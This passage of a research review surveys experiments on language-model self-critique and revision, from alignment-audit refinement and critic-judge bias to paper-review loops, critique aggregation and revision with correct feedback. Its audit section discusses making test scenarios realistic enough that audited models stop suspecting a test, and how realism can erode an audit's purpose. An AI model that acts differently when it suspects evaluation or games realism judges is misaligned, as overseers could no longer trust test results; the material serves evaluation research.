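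The procedure makes such a loss likely because the critic's task is to make the conversation look real, and real conversations seldom contain the temptations that an audit needs. The comparison in step 4 also selects for realism, so a revision that weakens the test can be chosen if it looks more natural. However, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism also improved among audits that had kept to their instructions about as well as before, so the loss does not explain all of the gain.

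They also traced the loss of adherence to the critiques. Adherence fell fastest when GPT-5.5 was the audited model and Sonnet 4.6 was still the auditor. In this set-up GPT-5.5 also wrote the critiques and chose between versions, so they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, using ten of the worst-affected instructions and eight rounds per move. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 49% of its critiques mentioned the audit's specific goal, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to comment on high-stakes situations, which left those moves closer to the original plan.

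The loss seems to have come from what GPT-5.5's critiques asked for, rather than from the complete rewrites it often supplied for the auditor to paste in. When new instructions reduced these rewrites from 20% of critiques to none, adherence did not recover (0.43, compared with 0.49 before). GPT-5.5 was critiquing another model's drafts, but a model critiquing its own drafts could cause the same loss if its critiques stray from the original task.

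When the auditor wrote two to eight versions of each move without any critique, and a copy of Sonnet 4.6 chose the most realistic one, realism barely improved and adherence did not fall. A combined method refined two or four versions in parallel, with two critiques each. Realism then rose more slowly with cost than when the system used only successive rounds, but adherence fell less.

The gains from extra rounds ended much earlier in two of the other systems. In *LLM Review*, most story scores were highest after three rounds, but the scores for scientific concepts and logic improved slightly until the fourth and then fell. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to six rounds with their role-based critics and saw a large gain in the first, modest gains up to the third and almost none after that.

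### When the judge resembles the critic

Suppose the same model criticises a draft and later scores the revision. If the reviser follows critique A's bad advice and cuts the last sentence of the Suez draft, the model will score the paragraph higher because the cut satisfies the same preference that produced the critique.

The fault-counting illustration shows how large this effect can be. Acting on a false fault lowers a revision's true quality by 1 point, but a judge who believes in the same false faults adds 1 point. A judge who believes in half of them adds a point for each of those and subtracts a point for each of the others, so these points cancel out on average.

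| Critiques | Real gain | Gain seen by a judge who shares half the false faults | Gain seen by a judge who shares all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.82 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 3.54 | 6.91 |
| 20 | −2.82 | 3.60 | 10.02 |

The judge that agrees with all of the critic's false criticisms scores the draft higher as critiques are added, even though the draft is getting worse. The scores from the judge that agrees with half of them level off. A flat curve can therefore hide a decline in quality if the judge resembles the critic, and an experimenter might conclude from it that extra critiques were wasteful but harmless.

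*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) applied this kind of loop to 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, edited it in response to the review and then reviewed the new version. It repeated this ten times. In the strictest of three settings, the model could make only superficial changes, such as clarifying the wording or reordering text. The table compares the first and last scores, and its first row is for unedited papers that the model scored again.

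| Setting | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Substantial changes neither requested nor forbidden | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any change, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Most of the score changes were noise, since more than half of the scores changed even when the papers did not. Superficial edits still raised scores slightly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected, of which 42% scored higher and 19% scored lower.

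The reviewer and the editor were the same model and used the same review prompt, and no person or other model reviewed the edited papers, so Hatzel and colleagues cannot say whether the papers improved. The editor may have made some arguments easier to follow, which would be a real improvement. But the setting that allowed no new substance raised scores the most reliably, which makes it doubtful that the gain reflected better research. Hatzel and colleagues had expected invented results to raise scores more, and suggest that the model mostly declined to invent them or that its changes introduced contradictions.

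Using the same judgements to select outputs and score them can also inflate a result, even without critiques. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor explore several versions of an audit and selected the most realistic. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the audited model, the selected versions seemed to beat real conversations 4.6% of the time, up from 2.0% for ordinary audits. But when they used half of the comparisons to select versions and the other half to score them, the rate was 1.6%, so the apparent gain was almost entirely luck. The same test with Sonnet 4.6 reduced the rate from 25.8% to 17.6%, still well above the 8.9% for ordinary audits. Keeping the best of many revisions can inflate the measured gain in the same way if the reported scores are the ones used to choose them.

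A similar judge is less of a problem in the audits themselves, because they are meant to convince the audited model. If Sonnet 4.6 finds a situation realistic, that is close to what the auditor wanted, whatever a person might think. There is also some evidence apart from the realism comparisons, as judges from outside the loop found that audited models said less often during the audits that they suspected a test. But a judge that looks only at realism cannot detect that an audit has stopped testing what it should. This was discovered only through a separate question about the original instruction.

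*LLM Review* used different models as critics and judge when it varied the number of writers, so the decline with more than three writers is harder to explain as a shared preference. Li and colleagues did suspect self-preference when GPT-4o both wrote and judged the stories. GPT-4o gave those stories its highest scores, but they differed less from classic science fiction than Llama-3.2-3B's did. GPT-4o is also a much stronger writer, so its stories may have deserved the higher scores.

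### Why the results differ

The systems that revise repeatedly use different rules for when to keep an earlier version, and these rules explain much of the difference between their curves.

| System | When the current version survives | Result of more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Review* | Never; every story goes through every round | Most scores peak at three rounds |
| Role-based critics | When every critic accepts it | Safety levels off after about three rounds |
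| Audit refinement | When the new version looks less realistic | Realism rises through 16 rounds; adherence falls |
| *Review Arcade* | When the proposed edit is not a valid one | After ten rounds, more scores have risen than fallen |

With role-based critics, later rounds affect only answers that some critic still rejects, so allowing more rounds can do little damage to the rest. In *LLM Review*, a good story has to go through the same revisions as a poor one, and each revision can make it worse. The repair-regression equation describes this situation. The audits avoid most regressions in realism because a less realistic version loses the comparison, but nothing in the loop stops a revision from undermining the audit's purpose. *Review Arcade* checks that an edit is of a permitted type and matches the text it replaces, but not that it improves the paper, which may be one reason over a fifth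 of the scores fell.

The value of extra drafts also depends on the task. Sampling new captions was the best method for video, but sampling new moves barely helped the auditor. Ahlqvist and colleagues explain that a critique can point to a specific unrealistic detail, which the auditor then removes, and that these corrections accumulate over the rounds. New samples come from the same auditor and tend to reveal the simulation in similar ways, so even the best of eight may be unconvincing. Video captions seem to vary more in what they get right, and the captioning model had learned from expert corrections to recognise good ones.

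Giving the auditor more turns did not close the gap either. Ahlqvist and colleagues let it explore several versions of an audit over 235 turns instead of 30, which took about as much computation as refining four alternatives with two critiques each. The most realistic version beat real conversations 18% of the time, compared with 28% for the critiques. Self-critique was therefore the better use of computation for realism in Sonnet 4.6's audits, but the worse one for accuracy in the video captions.

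## Experiments that change how critiques are filtered, merged or ranked

A fair test of an aggregation rule gives each version of a system the same critiques and changes only what the reviser receives. Few experiments do this. Many also change the number of model calls, and some score the critiques without revising a draft.

### Checking old objections before looking for new ones

In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a review of a research paper as itself needing correction. They use "major omission" for missing a serious weakness, such as the lack of a fair baseline, which is corrected by adding an objection. "Major overcritique" is keeping a serious objection that should be dropped or narrowed. For example, an objection that test data leaked into training should be removed if the paper documents a clean split.

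They first examined existing systems. One, built to find as many faults as possible, listed an average of 17.27 objections per paper and left an average of 16.62 of them without a decision on whether they were right. An earlier revision step had changed none of these undecided objections across 320 papers, because it revisited only objections that already had a provisional verdict.

Their own system, EquiReview-R, settles the existing objections before it looks for more:

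1. For each unsettled objection, it collects the strongest evidence for and against, and writes down what would decide the matter.
2. It then supports, narrows, refutes or merges the objection, marks it as resolved, or leaves it open. Refuted, merged and resolved objections disappear from the visible review.
3. It freezes the list and searches the paper twice for missing objections. One search does not see the list, and the other looks for aspects that the list does not cover.
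4. It adds the valid new objections, merges duplicates and decides whether to stop, continue or defer to a person.

The main test used 271 papers that were not used in development. EquiReview-R started from the objections of E3, a reviewer designed to miss little. A second version of E3 made about as many calls as EquiReview-R, but used them to generate more criticism.

| Method | Calls per paper | Objections shown | Papers with major omission | Papers with major overcritique |
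|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 17.6 | 14.4% | 15.5% |
| E3 with more calls | 23.7 | 21.9 | 13.7% | 17.3% |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.9 | 12.5% | 8.1% |

EquiReview-R cut major overcritique by 7.4 percentage points compared with E3, from 42 papers to 22 (95% interval 3.1 to 11.6 points). Omissions stayed within the limit that Zhang and colleagues had set in advance and fell by five papers, though that drop could be chance. The two larger systems wrote almost the same amount of text, about 25,000 tokens per paper, so extra computation does not explain the improvement. Tripling E3's calls left two fewer papers with a major omission and five more with a major overcritique. Both changes are in the direction the fault-counting illustration predicts, but they are too small to confirm it.

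Other tests suggest that the evidence check is the cause. Removing it raised overcritique to 14.2%, while removing either of the two searches raised omissions to about 17%. When the researchers inserted faults into papers, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of them and made false objections to 3.3% of the clean versions. E3 with more calls found 96.7% of the faults but made false objections to 10.8% of the clean versions, so EquiReview-R did not avoid false objections simply by criticizing less.

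Review length alone was a poor guide to when to stop. EquiReview-R's rule, which also uses unsettled objections and missing evidence, stopped on 142 papers, of which 8 had a major omission. Allowing for chance, the upper bound on the true rate was 9.9%, just under the 10% target. The upper bound for a rule based only on length was 13.2%.

An evidence check, unlike a vote, can remove a false criticism that the model keeps repeating, if a sentence in the paper refutes it. The check is less useful for objections that no passage can settle, such as a complaint about tone.

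All three judges in this experiment were versions of GPT-5.6, so they may share errors. They agreed less about whether an objection was major than about whether it was valid, although three quarters of the drop in overcritique came from cases where the two main judges agreed on importance. More importantly for revision, nobody revised a paper in response to the review, so it is unknown how much damage the removed objections would have done.

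### Short and long lists of comments

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discuss More, Comment Less*, did have the papers revised. In their system, RoundtableReview, GLM-5.2 plays six reviewers with different roles, such as academic expert and industry manager. Each writes up to three comments. The other five accept each comment, reject it or ask for improvements, and a comment is dropped if three of them reject it. Otherwise, its writer can revise or withdraw it. The reviewers then vote, with more weight for some roles, and a chair merges the surviving comments. Some of the disagreement is artificial, because each reviewer has to reject at least three comments.

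Two automatic writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each wrote 40 papers and revised them once. RoundtableReview gave them just over four comments per paper, compared with 15 to 18 from an ordinary GLM-5.2 review. The writing systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the critiques were not self-generated. Three judge models compared the revised papers.

| Writer | Judge | Long list better | Tie | Short list better |
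|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| ARIS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| ARIS | Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| PaperOrchestra | Qwen3.8-Max | 17.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |

The long list did better with ARIS, and the short list did somewhat better with PaperOrchestra. This pattern is uncertain, because when two automated reviewing systems judged the same papers, the short list was ahead with ARIS and the two lists were about level with PaperOrchestra. With ARIS, three people preferred the short list's revisions in 14 of 18 comparisons, but they read only six papers and agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

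When the judge models compared each ARIS revision with its own first draft, they found the revision better 92.5% to 97.5% of the time with the short list and 75% to 90% with the long list. The long list may have failed more often but produced larger improvements when it worked, which would explain why it still won or tied when the judges compared the two lists' revisions directly.

The reviews from a third system, AI Scientist-v2, averaged 12.7 comments, and the short list beat them in every combination of writer and judge model, so the number of comments alone does not explain the results. One of those comments, a fair request for more detail about how a paper had simulated wrong labels, led to a regression. The original method replaced each answer with the answer closest to it in meaning. The reviser added a minimum similarity and a random choice among the five closest answers, so the revision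 described a different method. A filter that removed only false criticisms would have kept this comment.

Comparing RoundtableReview with a version that omits the discussion but sends almost the same number of comments best isolates the discussion's effect. With the discussion, between zero and three more papers out of 40 were judged better than their first drafts, depending on the writer and judge, which is a small gain for the extra calls.

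Removing the weights from the vote had a larger but inconsistent effect. With ARIS, more comments passed (5.7 per paper instead of 4.3), and all three judges strongly preferred the resulting papers for scientific depth. With PaperOrchestra, fewer passed (3.6 instead of 4.2), and the share of papers that improved on their first drafts fell from about 88% to 53%. In both cases, the version that sent more comments did better, which seems at odds with the paper's title. But the weights also changed which comments passed, so the number of comments may not be why those versions did better.

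### Letting a leader choose

*Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation* (Bae and Kim, 2024) describes CRITICS, a story-writing system. Three GPT-3.5 critics each suggest a change to a story plan, one to its theme and setting, one to its structure and one to its ending. Another call, the leader, ranks the suggestions and passes on only the best one, so the reviser doesn't get a long list. After three rounds, an evaluator picks the best version of the plan.

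Human readers judged 84% of these plans creative and 78% coherent, compared with 57% and 67% for an earlier story-planning system. That comparison tests everything CRITICS adds, not just the leader. For the leader alone, Bae and Kim only compare example plans. In one written without a leader, Jake betrays his friends and they go on without him, but in the next scene he is investigating a conspiracy with them. In one written with a leader, a love triangle stays consistent throughout. The paper reports no counts or scores for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether plans written without a leader usually contain more contradictions.

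In the fault-counting illustration, a leader that always picks the most useful of three critiques gains 1.86 points on average, compared with 1.40 for passing on all three and 0.94 for picking one at random. To do better than passing on all three, a leader that otherwise picks at random must find the best critique more than half the time.

With five critiques, the perfect leader gains 2.18 points, about the same as keeping only the faults that appear in at least two critiques. Forwarding all five now gains only 1.06 points, and a leader that picks the best critique one time in ten can match that. Selecting one critique is therefore easier to justify when there are more to choose from, even if the leader rarely picks the best one.

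Choosing a good critique doesn't ensure that the reviser will follow it. In another test, people took the leader's role for 30 stories. The story changed every time, but the change matched the chosen critique only 83% of the time. With more rounds of critique and revision, GPT-4 rated the plans as more creative but less coherent, so CRITICS selects its final plan from those of all rounds.

### Revising at once or pooling the comments

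MAF, the system of specialised critics, acts immediately on comments about syntax and variable names and pools the rest. Nathani and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems containing irrelevant information to compare this mixture with pooling every comment and with acting on each comment immediately. The table shows how many problems the models solved.

| Model | No revision | All comments pooled | Each comment at once | Mixture |
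|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| ChatGPT | 73 | 69 | 73 | 78 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance in a test of this size. The largest is for ChatGPT, which solved nine more problems with the mixture than with pooling. When Nathani and colleagues used the correct answers to stop revision as soon as a solution was right, all six scores rose to between 80 and 85, and the gaps between the rules nearly disappeared. This suggests that the rules differed mainly in how often they led the model to change right answers to wrong ones.

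Nathani and colleagues use the term "over-refining" for the wider problem of revisions that spoil right answers. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.9% after two rounds of MAF, and to 45.5% after four rounds of Self-Refine. Self-Refine can stop when its critic finds nothing wrong, but this is harder with several critics. For example, the critic that checks for missing steps may approve a solution, and the reviser may then remove a step in response to another critic's comment. Nathani and colleagues therefore fixed the number of rounds, and found that two worked best.

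They also removed one critic at a time from ChatGPT's system. Without the critic for redundant steps, the number of problems solved fell from 79 to 70, and without the one for common sense it fell to 73. Removing the critic for missing steps or the one for variable names did not change this number. Merging the critics into a single prompt that listed every type of error produced good feedback on the first few types but much worse feedback on the rest.

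*N-CRITICS* (Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) also pools comments, but takes them from several different models as well as the model that wrote the draft. The paper does not test another way of combining the comments. With WizardLM-13B, average toxicity fell from 0.213 to 0.068. Adding critics helped up to four, after which the improvement levelled off. As with the role-based safety critics, the measure does not penalise false alarms.

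False comments matter more for factual questions, where a reviser may replace a right answer. Llama-70B improved from 73.2% to 78.0% on one set of questions and by about two points or less on two others. However, Mousavi and colleagues had already excluded smaller, 13-billion-parameter critics, whose comments had not helped on this task or had made the answers worse. In effect, they filtered the critics before collecting any critiques, so the gains apply only to the critics that remained.

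### Grouping comments by their cause

*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) groups comments by their underlying cause, whereas pooling keeps them as a list even when several describe the same problem. The system improves the prompts of several cooperating model calls rather than a draft. Its feedback is more reliable than ordinary self-critique because it uses the correct answers to training questions.

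Each failed question produces a comment on how a prompt should change. Earlier methods put these comments into random groups and joined them end to end. AgentGrad uses a model to group comments that call for the same correction and write one general comment for each group. It starts with the largest groups and keeps a new prompt only if that prompt does better on the group's failed questions and then on separate validation questions.

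In tests with GPT-5-mini, Chu and colleagues added this grouping to a version of their system that already identified which prompt to change. The score rose from 69.3 to 71.9 on questions that require combining several facts, and from 89.6 to 93.1 on a task that requires hiding private information from an outside model. The grouping also raised each score by about three points when the system had better information about what the faulty call should have written.

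The privacy task shows how random grouping can put conflicting comments together. In two failures, a model had revealed an organisation's name or a location, and AgentGrad combined the comments on them into a general rule about removing identifying details. In a third, the model had refused too much, so AgentGrad put that comment in a different group. If random grouping had put all three together, the prompt would have had to become both more and less cautious. Chu and colleagues did not test whether such opposing comments were what hurt the earlier methods.

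The general comments led to slightly fewer improvements on the failures they came from, but more of those improvements carried over to the validation questions. That is worthwhile for a prompt that has to work on thousands of future questions. A reviser with only one draft to improve might lose the specific detail and benefit less from the generality.

### Judging a critique by its revisions

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* tests the programs that result from each critique, whereas the systems so far judge critiques by reading them. A similar idea works in training. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, four models criticise the same answer. GPT-4 sorts their points into seven quality categories, then merges the good ones and corrects or drops the rest. A small model trained on the merged critiques did slightly better than one trained on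 GPT-4's critiques alone. GPT-4 scored the first model's critiques 5.17 out of 10 and the second's 5.07, and scored the resulting revisions 6.05 and 5.87.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs pairs of better and worse critiques. GPT-4 can rank a pair wrongly, so the researchers added a filter. Four models each revise the answer eight times in response to each critique, and the pair stays in the training data only if the critique GPT-4 ranked higher leads to better revisions on average. The table compares training with and without this filter, starting from a model already trained on merged critiques.

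| Training | Critique quality | Revision quality |
|---|---|---|
| Merged critiques only | 5.71 | 5.78 |
| Reinforcement learning without the filter | 4.84 | 5.99 |
| Reinforcement learning with the filter | 6.07 | 6.33 |

Without the filter, critique quality fell below that of the starting model, which the paper presents as a failure of training, but the revisions still improved. When the researchers trained a model without the evaluation criteria that GPT-4 had written for each task, its critiques scored lower (5.46 instead of 5.71) but its revisions scored higher (6.17 instead of 5.78). Choosing the critique rated highest can therefore mean choosing one that helps the reviser less.

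This filter takes too much compute for most everyday use because it needs 32 revisions per critique. It also depends on the model that scores the revisions, which may give higher scores to the wrong ones.

### Critiques that ask for incompatible changes

Two critiques conflict when no revision can satisfy both. Critique A of the Suez draft recommends cutting the last sentence, and critique B recommends lengthening it. The reviser could follow one critique or leave the sentence alone. If it tried to satisfy both, it might delete the sentence and then discuss shipping at greater length elsewhere, which would restore the material that A recommended cutting.

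When critiques conflict over a fact, such as whether the canal opened in 1859 or 1869, the reviser can look for evidence. Conflicts over length or tone depend on what the user wants, and the draft may not settle them. Checking each critique for truth will not help then, because both may be reasonable, so the reviser needs a rule for which one takes priority.

A short search found no experiments that deliberately introduce contradictory critiques. Several systems try to prevent conflicts but don't measure them. Nathani and colleagues revise variable names right away for this reason, and Bae and Kim instruct their leader to reconcile conflicts, but neither paper reports how often critiques conflicted or how those conflicts affected the draft. Jake's unexplained return could have happened because the reviser followed two incompatible suggestions, but it could just as well be an ordinary GPT-3.5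 error in a long plan. A DeepSeek system covered later avoids the problem by giving each critique its own revision.

A reviser that handles conflicting comments well must sometimes reject one. *ARIES* (2023), a collection of edits that scientists made to their papers after peer review, suggests that older models seldom did so. When GPT-4 wrote edits in response to reviewers' comments, it almost never treated a comment as mistaken, whereas the scientists sometimes did. The task did not test conflicting comments, so GPT-4 might have handled those differently.

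An experiment on conflicting critiques would also have to control for the amount of feedback, because two critiques are longer than one and the extra reading alone might make a revision worse. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) tested seven models on translations in six language directions, keeping the core critique the same while changing its form and supporting detail. Revisions lost less quality when the feedback took less work to use.

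One test would give the same reviser the same draft and two conflicting critiques, A and B, under four conditions: A alone, B alone, A and B together, and A with a critique that is compatible with it and matches B in length and quality. If A and B together gave worse revisions than A with the compatible critique, the amount of feedback could not be the reason. Repeating the test with the order of the critiques reversed would show whether the reviser was weighing both or just following the last one.

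## Experiments with feedback known to be correct

When a fault survives a revision, the critic may have missed it or the reviser may have mishandled a good critique, and the revised text usually doesn't show which. Suppose a system repairs 30% of a draft's faults. Its critic may report a third of the faults and its reviser repair 90% of those, or its critic may report 90% and its reviser repair a third of those. Further critiques could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

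To separate errors in the critique from errors by the reviser, researchers give the reviser feedback that is correct by construction. They grade the draft against a list of requirements and pass on the ones it failed, let the critic see the right answer, or have a program check the draft. If the revision still fails, the reviser is mainly at fault. But such feedback also contains information that a model criticising its own draft doesn't have, so the results are closer to an upper limit on how well self-critique can work than to a prediction of how well it will.

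### One true request at a time

Chen and colleagues built an evaluation called Mr Dre to test research agents in this way. It uses 266 research questions with expert-written rubrics, which average between 13 and 26 points depending on the source. Each test runs as follows:

1. The agent writes a report.
2. GPT-4.1-mini marks each rubric point as absent, partly covered or fully covered, and gives a reason.
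3. The system picks one or more points at random from those the report does not fully cover.
4. GPT-4.1-mini turns them into a request of the kind a user might write.
5. The agent revises the report, and GPT-4.1-mini marks every point again.

Two of the researchers checked 60 of the marks and agreed with 95.8% of them. They also read 50 of the requests and considered 98% actionable and 92% specific to the draft.

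The table compares revisions after one true request with revisions after the bare instruction to reflect. "Spoiled" is the break rate for points the draft already covered. Coverage is the weighted share of rubric points that the report covers. The changes in coverage are averages over the three sets of questions.

| Agent | Requests met | Spoiled, one request | Spoiled, reflection | Coverage, one request | Coverage, reflection |
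|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.9% | −5.9 | −2.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 20.5% | −10.1 | −5.9 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 8.5% | −8.5 | +3.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 31.5% | 9.9% | −5.0 | −0.3 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 11.4% | +0.3 | −0.5 |

For four of the five agents, a correct request left the report with worse coverage than no guidance did, even though the agents met over 90% of the requests. This could happen if the rewrite weakened other parts of the report. For example, if a draft covers 10 of a rubric's 15 equally weighted points, adding a missing point gains 1. But if the rewrite also reduces 3 of the covered points from full to partial coverage, worth half a point each, it loses 1.5, and the report ends up worse overall.

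The damage seems to come from rewriting the report rather than from the request itself. When the feedback concerned only formatting, such as adding a glossary or bolding key terms, the agents still spoiled 14% to 28% of the points already covered, and coverage fell for all five agents.

Citations also got worse. After one request for content, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the agent and the set of questions. (Tongyi's agent does not cite sources.) In one case, a user asked for more about the creative abilities of DeepSeek's R1 model, and the agent reorganised the report, cut its list of sources from 34 to 20 and dropped the citations from the text. Reflection was even worse for Perplexity's agent, which left out all citations in 68% of the reports it revised after reflection.

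Chen and colleagues then continued for three revisions on 75 of the questions, with a new request each time. Coverage rose slowly for OpenAI's agent, LangChain's and DR Tulu, but rose little or fell for the other two. After the third revision, the gap between each agent and a hypothetical one that met every request and made nothing worse ranged from 9% for OpenAI's agent to 26% for Perplexity's. The agents also undid their own earlier repairs. Perplexity's agent fully covered 90% of the requested points after the first revision, but after the third only 66% of all the points requested so far were still in place, even though the earlier requests remained in its prompt. Repeated reflection also lowered coverage and citation quality.

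### Several true requests at once

The results were much better when one message asked for several missing points. Coverage rose with the number of requests for all five agents. They still met nearly all of the requests, and on average they spoiled a smaller share of the points already covered. This is the clearest evidence that more feedback can improve a revision.

The arithmetic above explains part of it. If a rewrite lowers the score by 1.5 points whatever prompted it, one added point cannot offset the loss but three can. The drop in spoiled content is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents make less disruptive edits when they have more to fix. An agent that receives a single comment may also treat it as the theme of the whole report, as happened with the DeepSeek report, whereas three comments on different topics don't suggest a single theme.

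Some of the drop may come from how the measure works. The feedback can request changes to a partly covered point that also counts as already covered. As the feedback names more of these points, fewer remain that the agent could damage unnoticed.

The conditions were also very favourable. In one example, a user planning a food business wants a marketing strategy with at least four channels, the staff needed for each type of restaurant, and contact details and rough costs for design firms. All three requests are justified, none repeats another, and the agent can satisfy them all by adding material. Self-generated critiques contain repetition and descriptions of faults that don't exist, and may require incompatible changes. Chen and colleagues note that real feedback can be ambiguous or contradictory and that they did not test such feedback.

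Coverage also doesn't penalize length, so the material a report adds with each request can only raise its score. Perplexity's first drafts had the best coverage of the five partly because they were about twice as long as the others'.

The agents date mostly from 2025, and several ran on small models. After one request, OpenAI's stronger o3 version still spoiled 19.1% of the points it had already covered, though this test had only ten questions. More recent models have the same problem. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 842 of the revisions and judged that 22% satisfied none of the feedback, 34% some of it and 44% all of it. Many revisions that satisfied all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had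 met.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that models can handle many true comments together. Each of its 1,000 problems, which range from law and the humanities to mathematics, has a checklist of about ten items. In the guided version, the model is told which items its answer failed and revises, up to four times. In the other version, it can revise but gets no feedback. The table shows the share of answers that satisfied every checklist item, as graded by GPT-4.1.

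| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After revising with the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

An answer counts only if it satisfies every item, so a model would also have to restore any item that its revision broke. The strongest models evidently did this, but the smallest did not.

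The comparison favors guided revision because the feedback comes from the checklist used for scoring, and some items may reveal part of the answer. Lee and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist without telling it which items it had failed, and it reached 75.8%. Most of its difficulty when revising alone was therefore in working out what the answer needed. When they told models about only half of the items, the models fixed those but made little progress on the rest.

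More detailed feedback also led to better edits in *3DCodeEdit* (2026), where models edit programs that build three-dimensional objects and a reviewer comments on the result for up to eight rounds. Full feedback raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 64.7% to 85.6%, while giving it as much time as possible to reason about a single attempt raised it only to 74.7%.

### Two attempts to limit the damage

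Chen and colleagues tried two ways to make the research agents preserve what was already good. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a list of specific edits, with an instruction to change nothing else. In the other, a general-purpose model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, took over the revision from the research agent and could search the web up to ten times. They tested both on 75 questions with one request for content.

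| Agent and method | Coverage change | Covered points spoiled | Change in cited claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

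The edit plan nearly halved the damage to covered points, and the separate reviser cut it by almost two thirds. The separate reviser was better at leaving the rest of the text alone, perhaps because it was trained mainly to follow instructions, while research agents learn to search and write whole reports. Neither remedy solved the problem with citations, and the separate reviser made it worse for both agents. For formatting requests, the remedies reduced the damage by less than five points.

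The edit plan would be easy to try with self-generated critiques, since it needs one extra model call. However, it provides no way to check whether a requested change is justified, so it would also turn criticisms of nonexistent faults into precise instructions.

### Correct feedback that models fail to use

The research agents met nearly every request, but models do not always use correct feedback so readily. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions on subjects including competition mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error. It could see the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter hid the final answer from the model being tested. That model could try each question up to ten times.

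Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the researchers' target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. On the AIME mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target. On the graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answer as wrong. The Llama models also wrote feedback on their own answers with access to the solution. This generally worked better than only marking the answer as wrong, but not as well as GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, so a model's own critiques can be weaker than another model's even when it has the solution.

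To find out why some questions remained unsolved, the researchers had o4-mini sort the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, by cause on four of the tasks. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and at most 31% to poor feedback.

The paper's term for this failure, "feedback resistance", can mean either that a model ignores a correction or that it accepts the correction but still cannot solve the problem. The two studies may have found such different success rates because a request for a marketing strategy specifies what the research agent should write, while an explanation with the answer removed leaves the model with most of the mathematics to do.

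Multiple-choice questions offer better evidence that the models resist feedback. A model that never repeated a rejected option would solve every four-option question by the fourth attempt, but the models often returned to the same one or two options even after being told those options were wrong. Raising the temperature each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Generating 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed worked better, although accuracy still fell short of the target.

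Jiang and colleagues looked for reasons why models fail to incorporate correct feedback, and mostly ruled out the ones they tested. Models did not fail more often when they were more confident, when the question concerned a well-known subject or when the solution needed more steps. Different models also kept failing on different questions. As in the early experiments with an answer key, models revised only wrong answers, so the experiment cannot measure how often revision makes a correct answer wrong.

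### The same draft and the same feedback

A program can give more reliable feedback than a model that has seen the answer. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write short texts that satisfied rules a program could check. One task required an exact number of words and certain phrases. The other tasks had rules about the position of words, forbidden words, or the number and length of sentences. After each attempt, the program reported every rule the text still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times.

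Average success over the three types of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.0%, so the best current models can almost always act on exact feedback of this kind. Among the weaker models, size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.0% for Qwen3 32B.

A model might succeed more often simply because its first drafts are closer to the target. The researchers therefore had different models revise identical drafts on 240 of the exact-length tasks.

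| Other model | Its drafts, revised by itself | Its drafts, revised by Llama 3.1 8B | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model |
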